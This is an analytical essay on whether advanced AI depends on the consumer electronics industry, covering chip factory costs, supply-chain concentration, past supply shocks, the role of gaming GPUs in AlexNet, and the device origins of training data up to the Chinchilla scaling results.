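# Does Advanced AI Depend on Consumer Electronics? Chips, Connected Devices and the Limits on Compute and Data

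## What the dependence claim says

Current artificial intelligence (AI) depends on compute, the calculation used to train and run a model, and data, the text, pictures and other material from which the model learns. Both developed alongside consumer electronics. The factories that now make AI chips spent decades making chips for phones, computers and game consoles, and much of the training data came from people using those machines. The dependence claim goes further than this history, holding that AI that needs large amounts of data can exist only on top of a large consumer electronics base, meaning the connected devices people use and the industry that makes them.

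Whether the claim is right affects how forecasters should combine their views on AI with their views on trade, war and consumer spending. If AI can't advance without the device industry, a 20% chance that the industry collapses within ten years implies at least a 20% chance that AI progress stops. A forecaster who thinks AI depends only weakly on the industry could expect phone sales to halve and barely change the AI forecast. The geopolitical strategist Peter Zeihan, in *The AI race has been all the rage*, already expects a "technological regression" in which the world loses the ability to make AI hardware.

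Tim Hwang's *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) gave an early account of AI's reliance on the chip supply chain. Hwang asked who made the chips, while most writing of the time treated computing power as a quantity that had gone up. Nvidia, the main designer of the graphics processors that trained neural networks, owned no factory and sent much of its high-end production to TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry. Foundries manufacture chips to other firms' designs, and TSMC held 59% of that market in 2016. Hwang concluded that rivalry over AI would largely be rivalry over this supply chain. This establishes that AI needs the chip industry, but the dependence claim also requires that the chip industry (or AI itself) needs consumers. Most of the disagreement is about that second requirement.

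### Four links between devices and AI

One link between AI and consumer electronics is the cost of chip factories. A factory costs much the same whether it is busy or idle, so the cost of each wafer, the silicon disc that carries many chips through the plant at once, depends on how many the factory makes. Hwang put the price of the most advanced plant at up to $20 billion. If such a plant lasts five years, each wafer has to recover about $6,700 of that sum at 50,000 wafers a month, or about $67,000 at 5,000 a month. Device sales long supplied the volume, but any buyer's orders help spread the cost, and the buyers are changing. The research firm Omdia, in a forecast that eeNews Europe reported, attributes the growth of chip revenue in 2026 to concentrated AI demand rather than broad consumer demand. Fortune (2025) carried a warning that advanced chipmaking may become unsustainable if the AI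 boom fades. The dependence could therefore reverse, with consumer devices relying on AI demand to help cover the cost of factories.

Consumer electronics also supply data. Phones, cameras and computers record what people write, photograph and do, and models learn from these records. Hwang credits the growth of the consumer web with producing the pictures in ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labeled images that researchers used to train and compare vision systems. He also described ways to use compute in place of recorded data. A robot arm can practice in a simulator, and AlphaZero, a game-playing system from Google's DeepMind, reached champion level at Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, without any records of human games. These methods work when the simulator is accurate or when competition generates the examples. Hwang thought group social behavior would be harder to simulate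 than a robot's surroundings, which suggests that models should depend most on data from consumer devices when they are learning about people.

Device users also provide revenue for AI. They pay directly through subscriptions, and indirectly through the advertising and purchases that bring money to the companies now building data centers. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, notes that profitable technology companies with large cash flows finance much of the present investment, unlike the heavily indebted newcomers of the 1990s telecoms boom. A good part of that cash comes from people using phones, but the phones don't have to be new, and businesses pay for AI too.

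Finally, devices and AI chips share factories and materials. The evidence for this link is the firmest of all, but the link doesn't make either one depend on sales of the other. It exposes both phones and accelerators (chips built for the calculations of AI models) to the same earthquake or blockade. They also compete for supply in a shortage, as phone and computer makers found in 2025 and 2026, when AI buyers took a growing share of the world's memory chips.

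### A strong version and a weak one

The strong version of the claim is that advanced AI cannot be built or kept running without a large consumer base. The weak version is that AI would improve more slowly or cost more without one.

The difference is close to one that economists draw between losing an input and paying more for it. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of concentration in the AI supply chain, sets it out with an input's cost share. If a product costs C to make, and each unit uses a quantity x of an input at price p, the input's share of cost is

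θ = px / C

and a small percentage rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by θ times that percentage. For an input that makes up 2% of cost, a 10% price rise adds 0.2%. Gallium, a metal used in chips, is an extreme case: China produces about 99% of the primary supply, but the metal is a negligible part of a chip's cost, so its price hardly matters. Its absence would matter a great deal. The strong version has to be a claim of this second sort. There must be something that AI builders could not obtain at any price once the consumers had gone. If they could obtain it by paying more or waiting longer, only the weak version survives.

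How easily other suppliers can step in therefore matters as much as how heavily AI relies on the current one. The historian Chris Miller made this point in a talk that Carnegie Mellon University summarized. He said that relying on a good is less worrying when it has many sources or its production can expand easily, and that neither is true of semiconductors. According to the magazine Worth, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen is less concerned, seeing chip shortages as real but temporary because software keeps getting more out of less hardware.

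The strong version would be undermined if device sales fell steeply and stayed low for several years, while foundries kept opening new leading-edge lines (the newest generation of manufacturing, with the smallest transistors) because of AI orders, and models kept improving. One bad year would prove little, since factories that device buyers had already paid for would still be running. The strong version would be supported if a chipmaker canceled its next generation of manufacturing because phone makers had withdrawn, even though AI customers were offering to pay.

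The weak version would be hard to defend if device sales fell that far without making compute more expensive or slowing AI progress. It could also fail because making fewer phones might free up wafers and memory for AI and make compute cheaper.

Whether wafers that phone makers give up would become extra accelerators depends on the binding constraint, the input that currently limits output. Worth reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has named advanced packaging, the step that joins an accelerator to its memory, as a bottleneck even after capacity grew "probably four times" in under two years. As long as packaging is the binding constraint, the freed wafers do not become extra accelerators. But the constraint changes over time, so the same drop in phone sales could help AI in one year and not in another. By June 2026, TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) described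 a shortage of leading-edge foundry capacity as well, and Akimitsu finds that a typical new power plant in the United States waits about five years for a grid connection.

### One accelerator and one phone

Following a single accelerator and a single phone from design to finished product shows where a shock to one would reach the other.

Engineers use software from the same few vendors to lay out the circuits of phone processors and AI accelerators, but the designs differ. A phone processor has to run all day on a small battery, while an accelerator is a much larger chip that performs huge numbers of similar calculations in parallel and draws far more power.

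Both designs then go through lithography, in which a machine called a scanner prints the circuit pattern onto the wafer with light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes EUV scanners. The same scanner can print a phone processor on one wafer and an accelerator on the next.

AI and consumer electronics also share foundries. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) reports that in the second quarter of 2026, AI server chips kept two of TSMC's advanced generations fully booked, while stock-building for new iPhones lifted the company's sales. Demand also overlaps on older production lines. AI servers need power-management chips, and makers of televisions and computers also tightened the supply of some older processes that quarter by buying ahead.

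Phones and AI accelerators partly share a memory supply. Phones use low-power DRAM, the working memory that holds the data a processor is using. Accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is DRAM stacked and placed right beside the processor to feed it quickly. The same three companies lead in both. The products themselves are also overlapping more, because AI data centers now need ordinary memory as well. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) reports that server designs are moving from about one general-purpose processor for every four graphics processors toward one for one, which raises demand for LPDDR5, a low-power type of DRAM that phones also use. Phones and data centers both use flash storage too, phones for photos and data centers for files. DRAMeXchange reports that suppliers are investing in DRAM and HBM first, which limits new flash capacity.

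Accelerators and phone processors follow different production steps after the memory stage. The accelerator goes through advanced packaging, which mounts the processor and HBM on a common base with very dense wiring, a step a phone processor can do without. In final assembly, the accelerator goes into a server with heavy power and cooling equipment, while the phone processor is combined with a screen, a camera, a radio and a battery. Closing every phone assembly line would not remove any step in accelerator production, at least at first, but closing TSMC's advanced plants would stop production of both.

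The table gives the concentration at each step where market shares exist, measured by the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which is the sum of the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and US antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. For HBM the sum is 50² + 33² + 18², or about 3,900, which is between the scores for a market of two equal firms (5,000) and a market of three (about 3,300). The memory figures come from Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026).

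| Step | Leading suppliers | Index | On whose route | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Top three firms, 74% | 2,030 | Both | Akimitsu |
| Accelerator supply | One firm, about 86% | At least 7,400 | Accelerator | Akimitsu |
| EUV lithography | ASML, 100% | 10,000 | Both | Akimitsu |
| Foundry, Q2 2026 | TSMC 72.5%, Samsung 5.9%, SMIC 5.4% | About 5,300 | Both | TrendForce |
| DRAM, Q2 2026 | Samsung 38%, SK Hynix 25%, Micron 24%, CXMT 10% | About 2,750 | Both | Counterpoint Research |
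| HBM, Q2 2026 | SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% | About 3,900 | Accelerator | Counterpoint Research |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 | Accelerator | Akimitsu |

The foundry row covers both old and new processes, so it probably understates TSMC's share of the newest ones. Akimitsu also gives Taiwan 92% of leading-edge logic manufacturing, but that figure comes from a 2021 source, and Taiwan's position has weakened somewhat since. According to TechInsights, Intel and Samsung both had chips of the newest generation, 2-nanometer, on the market in the first quarter of 2026, ahead of TSMC. That doesn't mean they have the capacity to replace TSMC.

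### Stock and flow

A halt in production affects phones and accelerators differently, because the ratio of units in use to units made each year is very different for the two.

If a town has 100 phones and their owners replace a quarter of them each year, a year without new phones means 25 people keep an old phone longer than they meant to. Even if five of those phones break beyond repair, 95 people are still connected. A fleet of 100 accelerators that was due to double each year would have at most 100 after a year without new chips, instead of 200, and at most 100 after two years, instead of 400. In general, if a fleet would have multiplied by g each year, a halt of t years leaves at most 1/gᵗ of what its owners would otherwise have had. These numbers are illustrative, but the same contrast holds between any product that has saturated its market and any that is still growing fast.

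Wear makes the accelerator case worse, though it is unclear by how much. Zeihan says data center chips last three to six years. Most chips in a fleet that has been doubling annually are young, so at those lifespans only about 2% to 14% would retire in the first year of a halt. Other estimates of short lives mix wear with obsolescence. Marciniak observes that accelerators lose value quickly as more efficient generations replace them, unlike the optical fiber of the telecoms boom, and eeNews Europe quotes a critic of AI spending who calls the chips practically worthless after four years. In a halt there would be no newer generation, so an old accelerator that still worked would be worth more than before. These figures for lost value are therefore a poor guide to how long the fleet would keep working.

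The distinction also applies to the links between devices and AI. Data and revenue depend mainly on the stock, because people with three-year-old phones still write messages, take pictures and pay for subscriptions, and text already collected can still be used. Recovering factory costs depends on the flow, since a foundry earns nothing when someone keeps an old phone for another year. A slump in device sales would therefore affect AI first through the chip factories, if it affected AI at all, and only much later through the data.

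## Up to 2012: device sales pay for chip factories and graphics processors

Until about 2012, there were too few AI researchers to influence what chip factories made. They bought processors designed for offices, homes and games, at prices that mass production had already lowered. How much they gained depends on how steeply the cost of a chip falls as volume rises. The cost falls partly because a factory spreads its fixed costs over more wafers, and partly because its engineers get better at making them.

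### Fixed costs and Rock's law

A factory that costs F, lasts T years and processes N wafers a year adds

F / (T × N)

to the cost of each wafer, before wages, materials and interest. For the $20 billion plant in the earlier example, that was about $6,700 at a full volume of 50,000 wafers a month, and ten times as much at a tenth of that volume.

The factory's cost per chip depends on the chip's size. Suppose a wafer yields 500 phone processors or 60 of the largest AI accelerators. The factory then adds about $13 to the cost of each phone processor at full volume and $133 at a tenth of that volume. It adds about $110 to each accelerator at full volume and $1,100 at a tenth. An extra $120 would make a processor too expensive for most phones, but a data center operator paying $20,000 for an accelerator might well accept an extra $1,000. These chip counts and prices are illustrative, but in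 general volume matters most for cheap products, and a customer who pays enough per wafer can make up for a large shortfall in volume.

Factories have also become far more expensive. Moore's law, named after the Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Under Rock's law, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Moore credited Rock's law to Arthur Rock, a member of Intel's board, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist (2025).

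Rock's law has held only roughly. *From Moore's Law to Market Rivalry*, a white paper from the International Center for Law & Economics, puts the cost of a leading factory at a few million dollars in the late 1960s, low billions in the early 2000s, and $10 billion to $20 billion or more now. Doubling every four years from $4 million in 1968 gives about $2 billion in 2004, which fits, but about $66 billion in 2024, which is several times too high. Even so, costs rose enough to change who could own a factory. Construction takes three to five years, according to Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works*, so the owner commits the money long before knowing who will buy the chips.

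Chip companies responded by sharing factories. When a plant cost a few million dollars, a firm such as Intel or Texas Instruments could fill one with its own designs. As plants became more expensive, ICLE explains, foundries took over by pooling orders from many designers whose busy seasons differed, which kept the machines running. Nvidia could then design graphics processors, Qualcomm phone chips and Broadcom networking chips without owning a factory. TSMC has reinvested 30% to 50% of its revenue in buildings and equipment in most years since 2009. One year's phone and computer orders therefore helped pay for the factories built a few years later, and a small customer could use a production line it couldn't have financed alone.

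### The learning curve

Costs also fall with experience. The usual formula is

c(Q) = c₁ × Q^(−b)

where Q is the number of units made so far, c₁ is the cost of the first unit and b measures how fast the maker learns. Each doubling of Q cuts the unit cost by the same percentage, the learning rate, which equals 1 − 2^(−b). A learning rate of 20% means b is about 0.32. Ten times the cumulative volume then brings the unit cost down to 10^(−0.32), or about 48% of what it was.

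Most of this learning raises yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) notes that as much as 90% of output can be faulty early in a chip's production, and less than 10% later on. If the cost of processing a wafer stayed the same, raising yield from 10% to 90% would divide the cost of each working chip by nine.

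The 20% figure also comes from Irwin and Klenow, who used quarterly prices and shipments from 32 makers of DRAM between 1974 and 1992, covering seven generations of memory chip. No maker had published its costs, so they inferred them from prices and market shares, using a model of how competing firms choose their output. The estimates averaged 20% but ranged from 10% to 27%, so ten times the volume could reduce unit cost to anywhere from 70% to 35% of its earlier level. The industry had long quoted 28%. Irwin and Klenow traced that number through two government reports to a 1974 magazine article and a bank's newsletter, and found that it was based on a simple comparison of average prices with total output.

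They also found that experience with one generation of memory did little to lower the cost of the next. If that is generally true, the billions of chips that went into older phones and computers give today's factories only a small advantage, and each generation needs large orders of its own.

*Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026) reports a somewhat different result for foundries. It uses 17,089 survey responses from chip designers about the wafers they bought between 2004 and 2019, excluding memory. The estimated learning rate is 4.5% if a foundry learns only from making the same technology itself, 12% if experience also carries over between technologies in the same foundry, and 22% if production in other countries counts too. With ten times the relevant experience, cost would fall to 86%, 64% or 43% of its starting level, depending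 on which estimate is right.

The highest of these estimates relies on the fact that latecomers such as China entered the market at lower prices than the pioneers. Goldberg and colleagues interpret this mainly as learning from others, though they can't rule out temporary subsidies. The size of the learning effect is therefore less certain than the industry's confidence in it suggests. But in both studies the cost depends on how many chips have been made, not on who bought them. Engineers learn as much from making a wafer of military or data center chips as from making a wafer of phone chips by the same process.

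### Branwen's case for mass production

The writer Gwern Branwen applied these economics to AI in the essay *Slowing Moore's Law*, most of whose figures date from around 2012. Branwen argues that AI progress depends partly on cheap processors, which are cheap because a small number of very expensive factories make them in enormous quantities. The dependence should be strongest for brain emulation, a software copy of a human brain, which would need a huge amount of calculation. AI designed from scratch might need less if its designers find efficient algorithms.

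To show why knowledge alone isn't enough, Branwen imagines that research continues but every chip factory is gone. Engineers would still know how to make a modern processor, but they would be making small batches by hand, and every added complexity would make a batch more expensive. On this view, prices fall only with scale, so breaking the industry up into many small plants would make computing more expensive.

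Chip factories were already expensive relative to the revenue of the firms building them. Branwen gives TSMC's 2010 revenue as $14 billion and the cost of one new TSMC factory, Fab 15, as more than $9.3 billion. GlobalFoundries, a smaller rival, had revenue of $3.5 billion and was building a New York plant whose first stage cost over $4.6 billion, of which the state reportedly paid $1 billion. So even when device sales mainly funded the industry, governments paid a share, as they had through much of the Cold War by subsidizing research.

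The essay reproduces a 2012 chart by the engineer Luca Benini showing that 20 manufacturers could make chips at 130 nanometers, an old generation, but only five could at 22 or 20 nanometers, then the newest. Benini called this a "market volume wall" and predicted that "only the largest volume products will be manufactured with the most advanced technology". The fall from 20 manufacturers to five is good evidence that few companies could afford the newest factories. It's weaker evidence about which products can use them, because a factory needs to sell wafers, regardless of how many chips each wafer holds. At the chip counts in the earlier example, 100,000 wafers would hold either 6 million large accelerators or 50 million phone processors.

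Branwen's own example from the early days of computing supports the same reading. The designers of the IAS machine, an influential computer from the 1940s and early 1950s, chose a mass-produced vacuum tube called the 6J6 over premium-priced special tubes. Some colleagues thought this was a serious mistake. The designers tested 80 of the tubes on a vibrating plate for 3,000 hours, and only six failed. The finished machine used 1,979 of them. The ordinary tubes were cheaper and, if anything, more reliable, because manufacturers had made so many. One of the engineers attributed their availability to wide use during the Second World War, so the production volume that made this computer practical came largely from the war.

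Some of the essay's forecasts have failed. Branwen cited simple economic models in which chipmakers would stop building more advanced factories between 2015 and 2025 because the next one would no longer be profitable. A consultant's 2012 estimates also showed the cost of each logic gate rising after the 28-nanometer generation. Yet by early 2026 chipmakers were selling 2-nanometer chips. One reason such forecasts go wrong is that a more expensive factory can still make cheaper chips if it makes enough of them, as Ross explained in a 2003 article cited in the essay. By then, factories were processing twice as many wafers per hour as in the early 1990s, while a new plant cost about the same as in the late 1990s.

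### What three accidents did to prices

Branwen also collected examples of accidents at suppliers where production is concentrated, as evidence of how easily progress in computing could be set back. They help us judge how long recovery takes, although other market changes make each one's effect hard to measure.

On July 4, 1993, an explosion stopped production at a Sumitomo Chemical plant in Niihama, Japan. The plant made about 60% of the world's supply of an epoxy resin that chipmakers used to seal chips in plastic. The Los Angeles Times' *Explosion Destroys Tokyo Semiconductor-Material Factory* (1993) reported that the company had one month's stock. Within about a week, according to the trade publication Tech Monitor, distributors were asking $65 to $72 for a one-megabyte memory module that had cost $33. Large computer makers bought on long-term contracts, and the average price they paid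 rose much less, from $37 in May to $55.

Tech Monitor called this panic, since other resin makers had spare capacity and chipmakers had resin in their warehouses, and it was mostly right. In August Sumitomo still couldn't say when the plant would restart, and Tech Monitor reported that earlier estimates had been at least six months. But the plant was running again a little over four months after the blast, soon enough to prevent a resin shortage, as the Los Angeles Times' *Semiconductor Group Says Shortage of Chip Resins Averted* noted. According to Japan's Failure Knowledge Database, the effect on the electronics industry was limited for the same reason.

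The explosion probably explains the jump in memory prices in July 1993, but little of the plateau that lasted until about 1997. Branwen suggests that the explosion had lasting effects, which is hard to accept on the essay's own evidence. It quotes the analyst Jim Handy, who says that a memory shortage was already developing before the explosion, that chipmakers found substitutes for the resin within a week, and that other factors kept the shortage going until the end of 1995. One likely factor was demand for computers. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan describes a boom around Windows 95 that ended with far too much memory on the market.

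The second accident was much smaller. At 5:21 a.m. on December 8, 2010, the voltage dropped for 0.07 seconds at Toshiba's flash memory plant in Yokkaichi. Robert Charette, writing for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, reported that the plant was back near full operation by the afternoon of December 10, but that Toshiba expected to ship 20% less flash memory for two months. That is about 12 days' output, though the stoppage lasted less than two and a half days. The rest of the loss was half-finished chips that the interruption ruined. Toshiba had about 35% of the market, so the expected cut was roughly 7% of world supply.

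Flash contract prices rose 3-11%, far less than prices rose in 1993 (TrendForce, *1H'Dec. mainstream MLC NAND Flash contract price rebounded 3-11%*, 2010). Part of that rise may have come from memory card makers restocking low inventories. A longer outage of 13 minutes at a Toshiba plant in June 2019 cut the world's flash output for the quarter by an estimated 16%.

The floods in Thailand in October 2011 did the most lasting damage, but to hard disks rather than chips. Thailand assembled about 40% of the world's disk drives, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Lessons of Thailand’s Flood*; Branwen puts the affected share of manufacturing at a quarter. Water stood 1.8 meters deep at Western Digital's factory. Semiconductor Digest (2012) reported that the company's shipments fell 51% in the last quarter of 2011, while those of its rival Seagate, whose Thai plant stayed dry, fell 8%. Western Digital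 sent divers to retrieve machines while the factory was still flooded, resumed production 46 days after the flood, and returned to normal capacity a couple of months after that.

Prices took much longer to recover. Supply Chain HQ's *Hard disk drive prices will remain high until 2014* (2012) shows the average drive price rising from $51 to $66 in one quarter and staying there, even as shipments climbed back toward their old level over 2012. The online backup company Backblaze was paying about $0.04 a gigabyte in September 2011 and didn't get that price again until September 2013. Branwen worked out the setback from a personal purchase. A 1.5-terabyte drive had cost $51 in March 2011, and on the old trend, in which prices halved every year, the same capacity should have cost about $25 a year later, but it cost $100. Prices had missed one halving and reversed another, which Branwen counts as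 two years of lost progress.

But several things happened to the disk industry at about the same time as the flood:

- The makers merged. Bennato, Davies and colleagues count three mergers in 2011 and 2012, and by early 2012 the top two firms held 85% of the market. Igami and Uetake (2020), in *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics*, describe this as the end of a longer decline from a dozen makers to three. An analyst quoted by Supply Chain HQ thought the mergers would keep prices high after output recovered.
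- Worried computer makers signed long-term contracts that fixed prices about 20% above the pre-flood level.
- Disk technology was running into physical limits. A report on computing for particle physics, *Snowmass 2013 Computing Frontier Storage and Data Management* (2013), considered the 30-year run of exponential gains in capacity per dollar "almost certainly over", and expected no big jump in density for most of the decade.
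- Laptop buyers were moving to flash memory, which weakened the market for new disks.

The timing also counts against the flood as the main cause. DSHR's Blog (2017), which follows the cost of long-term data storage, finds that the price decline had started to slow in 2010, a year before the flood. Prices also never caught up afterward, and a flood can explain two bad years but not a slowdown that lasts a decade. Branwen predicted that a dollar would buy 79 gigabytes by August 2014, but it bought 33. Backblaze's cost per gigabyte fell 45% in the two years to January 2011, but according to StorageNewsletter, it took almost six years, from 2017 to late 2022, to fall 56%.

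Recovery times in the three cases are fairly encouraging. Toshiba's plant needed days to recover, the other two needed months, and disk shipments across the industry took most of a year. But in every case the owners had customers waiting, and high prices helped to pay for repairs. IEEE Spectrum reports that gross profit margins at Western Digital and Seagate rose from about 20% before the flood to about 30% after it. The accidents offer little evidence of what would happen if the customers disappeared, because prices would then fall and the owners would have much less reason to rebuild.

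The Thai flood provides one small example of lost device sales hurting chipmakers. A shortage of disks forced computer makers to limit their shipments in early 2012. Companies that made DRAM then lost business even though their factories were undamaged, and they already had more DRAM than they could sell.

### From games to AlexNet

AI came to depend on a type of chip built for games. Hwang calls the prominence of graphics processors in AI the result of "an unexpected historical convergence", because their makers designed them for pictures. A game that fills a high-definition screen 60 times a second must calculate about 124 million colored dots every second, mostly by applying the same few operations to each one. A graphics processor divides this work among many small cores. A neural network, a program that learns by adjusting many numerical weights, also spends most of its time on simple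 multiplications and additions that can run at the same time.

Players' purchases of these chips helped to fill the foundries and covered the cost of design, which is the same whether a company sells ten chips or ten million. A consultant whom Branwen quotes put the design cost of a complex 14-nanometer chip at $200 million to $500 million. Graphics processors of 2012 belonged to older generations that cost less to design, but even at $100 million, a chip sold only to 10,000 researchers would have to recover $10,000 of design cost from each, compared with $10 each if it sold to 10 million players.

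For some years researchers could use this hardware only by writing their calculations as graphics operations. Nvidia removed most of that difficulty in 2007 with CUDA, a set of tools for writing general-purpose programs for its graphics processors in a version of C, a common programming language. CUDA programs ran on the cards in ordinary gaming computers. In 2009 Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng, whose work Hwang cites, showed that graphics processors could train large neural networks much faster than a standard processor.

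In 2012, AlexNet, a neural network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, changed the field with its result in an annual contest to recognize objects in photographs from ImageNet. Its error rate was about 15%. According to Hwang, no team in 2010 or 2011 had got below 25%. They trained AlexNet in five to six days on two Nvidia GeForce GTX 580 cards, a model sold to gamers for about $500. Each card had only 3 gigabytes of memory, too little for the whole network, so they split it between the two.

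The timing supports a qualified version of the claim that there would be no modern AI without video games. Neural networks dated from the 1950s, and for much of their history most computer scientists regarded them as slightly disreputable. Hardly anyone would have spent $100 million on a chip for them in 2005. Because gamers had already paid for the development of graphics processors, a few academics could test neural networks without first persuading an investor that the idea would work.

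Large neural networks could have been trained without consumer graphics cards, but more slowly or at greater cost. If a standard processor had been 20 times slower than the two cards, AlexNet would have taken about four months to train instead of six days. That would have allowed far fewer experiments, but the result would still have been possible. In 2012 researchers at Google and Stanford trained another large neural network on 16,000 standard processor cores, which few universities could have afforded. Even those cores belonged to a family of processors that had become cheap through sales of personal computers. The military and scientific laboratories also bought fast parallel computers, and might eventually have supported a suitable chip at a higher price.

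So the history up to 2012 fits the weak version of the dependence claim much better than the strong one. Consumer demand made the computing power AI needed available sooner and lowered its price, at a stage when AI had almost no customers of its own. That help mattered less once companies could see a use for neural networks. Within a few years Google was designing its own chips for them, at first only for running finished models and by 2017 for training as well. It still relied on outside foundries to make the chips, and those foundries were still busy with phone and computer orders.

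## 2009 to 2022: connected devices supply the training data

AlexNet needed labeled photographs as well as graphics cards, and its designers got both cheaply because other people had already paid for them. Researchers built most of the large training datasets of 2009 to 2022 in a similar way, by collecting pictures and text that people had put online for their own reasons. Connected devices were therefore necessary for AI to develop as it did. Whether AI needs more of them every year depends on how fast this material grows and how much of it developers have already used.

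### Photographs and video

ImageNet, the image collection used to train AlexNet, dates from 2009. Its makers took nouns from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and searched for matching pictures on the photo-sharing site Flickr and on search engines. They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to confirm what each picture showed. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) report in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* that by August 2014 the collection had 21,841 categories, with an average of 650 pictures each. The 2010 ImageNet contest used 1.46 million pictures, while PASCAL VOC, an older contest, used 19,737 that year.

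People online therefore supplied the labels as well as the pictures, and the labels were harder to get. *Image recognition from raw labels collected without annotators* (2019) describes a search of Flickr uploads from 2014 to 2019 for 100 of ImageNet's categories. The search found 1.45 million pictures, 11 times as many as ImageNet's training set had for those categories, but nobody had checked them.

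The best evidence on which devices took such pictures comes from YFCC100M, a collection that Flickr's owner Yahoo released in 2014. *YFCC100M* (Thomee, Elizalde and colleagues, 2015) describes its 99.2 million photos and 0.8 million videos, uploaded between 2004 and 2014. The 25 most common camera models took about 30 million of the photos. Twenty-two of them were Canon and Nikon single-lens reflex cameras, and the other three were iPhones, which took only 8% of the 30 million. The photos also came from few people, since *Large-Scale Deep Learning on the YFCC100M Dataset* (2015) reports 578,268 photographers, an average of about 170 photos each.

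YFCC100M leans toward serious photographers because it includes only pictures whose owners had chosen a license that allowed reuse. By 2015 iPhones were the most popular cameras on Flickr as a whole, but ImageNet's makers had already collected much of the dataset, so phones probably supplied a small part of it. Most of the cameras could not go online, so their owners had to copy the pictures to a computer before uploading them.

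Phones probably mattered more for video, although there is no similar count of the cameras used. In 2012, Google and Stanford researchers trained a large network on 10 million still images from YouTube videos. Thomee and colleagues report that by 2015 people were uploading 300 hours of video to YouTube every minute. Researchers used very little of this. Sports-1M, a large video dataset from 2014, had a million clips. Much home video also contains little language to learn from. When Thomee and colleagues checked about 120 Flickr videos that had sound, 60% contained no speech.

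### The text behind GPT-3

Language models learned mainly from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of public web pages that goes back to 2008. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on its GPT-3 model, reports that the company downloaded 41 monthly snapshots from 2016 to 2019, totaling 45 terabytes of compressed text. OpenAI kept the pages that most resembled writing it already considered good and removed near-duplicates, which left 570 gigabytes, a little over 1% of the original size.

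OpenAI added smaller collections and gave them extra weight. The table measures text in tokens, the pieces a model divides text into. Each token is about three quarters of an English word. The last column is partly inference because none of these datasets records which devices people typed on.

| Source | Tokens collected | Share of training | Times read | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 410 billion | 60% | 0.44 | Web pages, mostly typed on computers |
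| WebText2 | 19 billion | 22% | 2.9 | Pages that Reddit users linked to |
| Books1 | 12 billion | 8% | 1.9 | Books found online |
| Books2 | 55 billion | 8% | 0.43 | Books found online |
| Wikipedia, English | 3 billion | 3% | 3.4 | Volunteer editors, mostly on computers |

By 2020, OpenAI already preferred to repeat good text rather than use all the text it had. It had about 500 billion tokens for GPT-3 and trained the model on 300 billion, repeating Wikipedia more than three times and leaving out over half of the filtered Common Crawl text.

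WebText2 consists of pages that people linked to on the discussion site Reddit and that earned at least three points from other users. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reports that an early version contained 20.3 million documents. Phone users may well have helped choose these pages by voting, even if they wrote few of them.

*A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) notes that OpenAI never released its two book collections. Another collection, Books3, may resemble them. It contained about 200,000 books from pirate sites, most of them published in the previous 20 years, according to *Did the Neurons Read your Book?* (2023). Most of their authors would have written on computers. Books3 was part of *The Pile* (2021), an 800-gigabyte English dataset that also included research papers in LaTeX, a typesetting language that hardly anyone writes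 on a phone.

People type huge amounts of text on phones, but much of it goes into private messages. The 2024 revision of *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) estimates that the 100 billion messages a day carried by Meta's messaging apps in 2020 amounted to 165 trillion tokens a year. The paper's own figure of 0.8 words per token would give nearly 260 trillion. Even at the lower number, one day of messages contained more text than GPT-3 was trained on. Almost none of it is public, so up to 2022 language models depended much more on personal computers than on smartphones.

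### Why data became a limit

In 2020 it looked as if data would not run short for a long time. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of many sizes and measured the loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next token. When only the amount of data D holds a model back, they found that

loss = (D₀ / D)^0.095

where D₀ is a constant. Doubling the data multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.095), or about 0.94, a 6% improvement. They also worked out how to divide a growing compute budget between a larger model and more data. With ten times the compute, the model should have 5.4 times as many parameters (numerical weights) but read only 1.9 times as much text. Larger models, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, need fewer tokens to reach a given loss. GPT-3 followed this advice, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 tokens per parameter.

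Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind reached a different answer in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained over 400 models and found that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. With ten times the compute, each should be about 3.2 times as large. They traced part of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, which makes a model's adjustments smaller as training goes on. Kaplan's team had used one schedule for runs of every length, so a model measured partway through a run looked worse than it would have after a shorter run with its own schedule. Many of the Kaplan team's models were also very small.

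DeepMind tested the new rule by building Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its earlier model, Gopher, was trained with the same compute but had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks, and its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb in the field.

GPT-3 shows how much this changed. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about

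C = 6 × N × D

arithmetic operations, which for GPT-3 comes to 3.15 × 10²³. If D is 20N, then C is 120N², and the best model for that compute has N = √(C/120), or about 51 billion parameters. It should read about 1 trillion tokens. That is more than three times what GPT-3 read, and twice everything OpenAI had collected for it.

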